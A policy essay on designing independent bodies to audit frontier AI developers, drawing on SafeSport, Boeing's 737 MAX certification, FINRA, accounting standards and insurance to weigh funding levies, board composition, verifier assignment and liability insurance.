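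The Olympic Committee commissioned the investigation itself, yet the findings were devastating for its leaders. The investigators interviewed more than 100 people, had access to a huge number of documents, and knew the Committee had promised to publish their findings. Company funding is therefore less of a risk in a single inquiry with full access and guaranteed publication than in an audit whose author hopes to be hired again next year.

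In 2020 Congress barred the Committee and the governing bodies from interfering in SafeSport's investigations, and barred their former employees and board members from working at SafeSport for two years after leaving. It also wrote the Committee's annual payment to SafeSport into law, so that the Committee couldn't cut it after an embarrassing case. The payment stayed the same while SafeSport's caseload grew, so an AI levy should rise with the amount of work. It is hard to tell whether the reforms reduced abuse, because athletes who trust a system more will also report more.

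### Boeing: very good access, wrong employer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf for decades. By the time it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. These employees checked that designs met federal rules, but Boeing hired and paid them.

The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, and some of the FAA officials making important decisions did not know. False sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

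A House committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated, and had called the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

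Access was not enough at Boeing, where engineers were reluctant to pass on what they learned. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would work inside AI companies, where they could learn as much as those engineers did and be just as reluctant to pass it on. The safest arrangement is for someone other than the AI company to employ them, and for their reports to go to the public agency and the developer at the same time.

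Commercial flying became very safe while the FAA was delegating much of its certification work, so the 737 MAX case doesn't show that delegation always fails. The agency could not have hired enough engineers to do all the work itself. But it delegated more of the 737 MAX work as the project went on, from 28 of 87 certification plans handed to Boeing at the start to 79 of 91 by the end. Delegating more of the work makes it harder for an agency to notice what is missing.

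It is difficult to make people independent of a company that employs them. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and strengthened the rules against interfering with them. An expert panel that the same law created reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit but could still retaliate against the unit's members, for example through their pay.

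### Horseracing: promising figures, uncertain cause

Racing has a simple measure of safety, the number of horses that die from racing injuries per 1,000 starts. According to the Jockey Club's national database, the rate was 2.00 in 2009 and 1.39 in 2021, the last full year before the national safety rules took effect. In 2023 it was 1.23 at tracks under the new authority and 1.63 at other tracks. In 2024 the rates were 0.90 and 1.76.

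The death rate at tracks under national rules fell by about a quarter in one year while the rate elsewhere rose. This is encouraging, but deaths had already fallen by 30 per cent in the 12 years before the rules. California and some other states had introduced tougher veterinary checks after a series of deaths at Santa Anita in 2019. The tracks outside the national system have different horses and surfaces, and they hold far fewer races, so their rate can change a lot by chance. The doping rules came ten months after the safety rules, so it is difficult to separate their effects.

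It is even harder to attribute any gain in safety to the independent majority on the authority's board, because racing got that board, uniform rules and tighter inspections in the same reform. The record does suggest that an industry can pay for a body that makes it safer, but it is weaker evidence about who should sit on the board.

### Who should sit on the board

FINRA's bylaws require its public governors to outnumber those from the industry. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three to represent small firms, one for medium-sized firms and three for large ones. A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a broker or dealer, but someone who has retired from the industry may qualify. The rule therefore does more to limit current conflicts of interest than to exclude people who share the industry's outlook.

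PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, accuses FINRA of "running into the arms of the securities industry". Its members make a living from these disputes, so they are not neutral, but some recent changes fit the complaint. FINRA now examines certain firms every six years instead of every four and normally gives advance notice, according to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*. It also had two outsiders with industry ties review its enforcement work. Six years between examinations may be sensible for low-risk brokers, but AI developers could release several generations of models in that time.

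Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) that self-regulatory organisations should have only a narrow role in AI. He draws on the history of finance to argue that they can be part of AI regulation but never all of it. He worries about a system that serves a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

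FINRA's history partly supports him. Its own 2009 review found that between 2003 and 2005 it had received credible warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford, who was running a $7 billion fraud, and had not investigated them properly. But SEC staff had suspected Stanford since the 1990s and had not stopped him either. The case is good evidence against relying on a self-regulator alone, but not that a public agency alone would have done better.

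Steele's limit would still allow a private body to test models while a public official decides what happens to them. But it would rule out the version of Hassabis's plan in which a private body can itself keep a model off the market.

Supporters of self-regulation reply that outsiders don't know enough. Michael Selig, chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, said in *Keynote Remarks At FINRA 2026 Annual Conference* (2026) that modern markets are too complex and fast-moving for government agencies to oversee alone. His agency itself relies on a self-regulator. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, has called for a structure with "more industry voice", according to InvestmentNews' *SEC, FINRA partnership necessary to 'keep a pulse on the market'*. But even SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, recommends reforms to FINRA in its *HFSC Hearing*, while calling the self-regulatory model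 valuable.

The argument from expertise is stronger for AI than for broking, because much of the knowledge about frontier models exists only inside a few companies. An engineer who has trained one will know where a developer could hide a weakness. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* adds that an industry-funded body could pay market wages, which the government can't. It accepts that capture is a danger but points out that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying. It argues that a formal process would at least give outsiders a place. Outsiders would have that place only if they had votes and enough technical staff to use them well.

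A standards body can use industry experts without letting them keep their industry jobs. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, proposes an independent standards board modelled on the one for international accounting in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). In 1973, the accounting profession set up a committee in London to write common standards. For 25 years it was what Gadinis calls "a club". The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. From 2001, its members worked full-time, gave up their positions at accounting firms, and received salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009, a group of public regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

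For AI, Gadinis wants a written standard and a corps of auditors to check that each laboratory has followed it. Developers already have safety frameworks, internal reviews and model documentation, he argues, but nobody independent confirms that the developers did what they claim. He has little faith in corporate structures alone, and cites the failure of OpenAI's non-profit board to control its chief executive.

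The model is attractive because it would bring in people with industry experience and then cut their ties to the industry. But the club took 28 years to become independent, and did so only because a public regulator forced it to. A veto over appointments would also give too little public control over binding AI standards in the United States, where a public agency has to be able to change them.

Political pressure can also reach such a board. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European governments threatened to override the international standards, and the board that sets them let banks reclassify some assets without its usual public consultation. The American board loosened its own rules on valuing assets in April 2009, weeks after members of Congress berated its chairman at a hearing. Full-time members with secure salaries can resist a company's complaints, but they had much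 more trouble resisting legislators who could take their job away.

An independent AI board could still do well at writing test methods. It might have nine full-time members on fixed terms, chosen for their knowledge of model training, security, biology and measurement. They would sell their shares in AI companies before joining and could not work for a frontier developer for two years after leaving. The companies could advise the board through a separate, non-voting committee, and the board would publish that advice where security allowed. The two-year wait could put off good candidates, so the body would probably have to pay former members for part of it.

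### The supervisor's independence

A private body can have independent directors and still be supervised by an agency whose leaders the president can dismiss, as *Trump v. Slaughter* now allows. Gadinis says the Treasury wants an AI equivalent of FINRA that reports to a Treasury official, while Fortune cites a Bloomberg report that the SEC would supervise it.

The agency's technical staff may also become easier to dismiss. A policy completed in February would let the administration reclassify about 50,000 civil servants and strip them of protection from dismissal. According to the Korea Times opinion article *AI has no future without credible regulation* (2026), an expert who found a favoured company's model unsafe could then lose her job for it. Opponents are challenging the policy in court.

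In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, Andrew Freedman concludes that Congress should stop trying to protect political decisions from politics and "insulate the facts" instead. Under his proposal, private testers would measure what models can do, and the government would decide how to respond. Freedman runs Fathom, the non-profit that promotes competing verifiers.

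In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, AI policy researcher Keller Scholl doubts that facts are so easy to protect. He points out that good evidence of vaccines' safety has not kept them out of politics. Independence from the president also does not make testers independent of the companies that pay them. Before 2008, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to their paying customers' mortgage investments. They were penalized only much later, and the penalties did not threaten their survival. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, its accountants paid a fine of only $745,000.

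The president can't fire private testers, which Freedman rightly sees as an advantage. But an agency that can withdraw the body's recognition at any time can threaten all of them at once. The agency should therefore have to hold a hearing before it withdraws recognition, and give written reasons that a court can review. An official who overrules a finding should also have to send it, with an explanation, to the relevant committees of Congress, so that officials who favour a company can't do so secretly.

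Secrecy is already a problem. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that the Trump administration is regularly blocking frontier AI releases on unspecified criteria. Neither developers nor outsiders can easily tell whether such decisions are based on safety or favouritism.

### A levy, worked through

An industry levy could protect the body from annual fights over government funding, but a few companies would supply nearly all of its money. The table below assumes that the body needs $200 million a year, twenty times the budget of the federal AI testing office, and that five developers together spend $150 billion a year on computing. Each developer's spending figure is invented. The third column divides the body's budget in proportion to spending, and the fourth limits each developer's share to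 a quarter.

| Developer | Spending on computing | Proportional levy | Levy with a 25 per cent cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $80 million | $50 million |
| B | $40 billion | $53.3 million | $50 million |
| C | $30 billion | $40 million | $50 million |
| D | $15 billion | $20 million | $37.5 million |
| E | $5 billion | $6.7 million | $12.5 million |

Without a cap, the largest developer would supply 40 per cent of the budget. The levy would be a minor expense for the developer, equal to 0.13 per cent of its computing bill, but losing the money would severely impair the body's work.

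The cap cuts the largest share to 25 per cent but moves the cost to smaller companies. Developer E would pay nearly twice as much as before, and its fee would be three times as large a share of its computing bill as developer A's. The cap could not go below 20 per cent, because five companies have to cover the whole budget. The government could pay half the budget, which would reduce developer A's share to 20 per cent without charging the smaller companies more. But Congress could then cut that funding in a dispute.

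A better approach would keep the levy proportional and remove the developers' power to withhold it. The supervising agency could collect the money a year in advance and penalize late payment. The body could also build a reserve equal to one year's budget. If developer A then refused to pay its $80 million, the reserve would cover the gap for two and a half years, which should be long enough to win a court case. No developer should be able to earmark its money for particular tests or staff.

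A large contributor would still have influence, since it could complain that it pays 40 per cent of the bill and threaten to move work abroad. A levy therefore does much less to stop the body from going easy on a company it is afraid to offend than it does to stop companies from paying for favourable reports.

### Government-assigned verifiers

Tech Policy Press has noted that many testing organisations are small and at risk of becoming financially dependent on the companies they test. ARI's blueprint addresses this by combining government examiners with two sets of private verifiers, introduced in stages. At first, the government would examine every covered developer itself. Once enough private verifiers had qualified, each developer would choose one for each type of risk, such as cyberattacks, and the government would continue its own examination. In the last stage, the developer would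 still choose one verifier and the government would assign a second.

All fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs. The blueprint also requires examiners to rotate periodically and restricts staff from moving between examiners and developers. A large difference between two assessments would trigger a review, and a verifier that acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

This design resembles the Gujarat package more closely than the other proposals do. The assigned verifier would partly check the one the developer chose, and a lenient verifier would know its report might look odd beside the other verifier's. The developer's choice adds little to safety, but it may let the developer use a specialist who understands its systems. If only a few verifiers qualified, the government could assign both.

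ARI would also limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from any one developer. With equal fees and a cap of 25 per cent, a verifier with no other business would need at least four of the five developers as clients. This would be worse for security because the verifier would have access to nearly every frontier laboratory. Counting income from other work, such as testing banks' computer systems, could let a verifier meet the cap with fewer developers, but a verifier with many other clients may have fewer frontier specialists.

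The government would still decide whether a developer's safety plan is good enough, and would always do some of the examinations itself. This is probably the blueprint's best feature, since an agency that never tests models will struggle to judge those who do. It is also the hardest to carry out, because the federal office has too little money for the job now, and spending the levy only on private verifiers won't change that. The law should give part of the levy to the supervising agency.

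### Mandatory insurance

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes replacing verifiers that developers choose and pay with compulsory liability insurance. The insurer would have a reason to assess the risk honestly, because it would lose its own money if it underestimated the risk.

An insurer might also pay for safety work that no developer would fund alone. LawAI compares this to fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses around it. Its owner doesn't gain from that, but a company that insures the whole street does. Similarly, an insurer covering several AI developers could gain from funding research that makes all their models harder to misuse.

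The main weakness is that an insurer cares about the losses it has to pay, which can be much smaller than the harm. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected harm is $100 million a year. But if the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million a year, so it would have little reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster. A safe harbour or immunity for developers would weaken its incentive further, because fewer claims would succeed.

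Insurers also need to know what they are insuring, but CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they often can't tell which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and still did not develop a good way to verify customers' security. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have already sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tech Policy Press. These problems mostly concern businesses that use AI, but frontier developers could be even harder to insure, because insurers have no record of past catastrophes from which to set a price.

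The developers could instead insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) compares this to the mutual insurers that large American law firms have formed despite competing for clients. Each developer would pay part of the cost of another's catastrophe, so it would have a reason to watch its rivals and share safety techniques, but also to hide its own problems from them. A mutual owned by five developers would draw its board, money and probably staff from the industry it was judging, so it could not replace an outside auditor.

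Another option is the catastrophe bond, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* raises the possibility of making it compulsory. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them regular interest. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which becomes available to cover losses. This could bring in more capital than ordinary insurers would risk, and the public could see from a rising interest rate that investors were worried. But investors would be guessing at the risk unless someone independent had examined the model.

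Insurance therefore works better alongside audits than in place of them. The body could give the insurer its findings under strict confidentiality, and the insurer could charge more for a model with poor results. A developer disputing a failed cyber test would then also face a sceptical insurer, which couldn't keep the model off the market but would lose money if the test was right.
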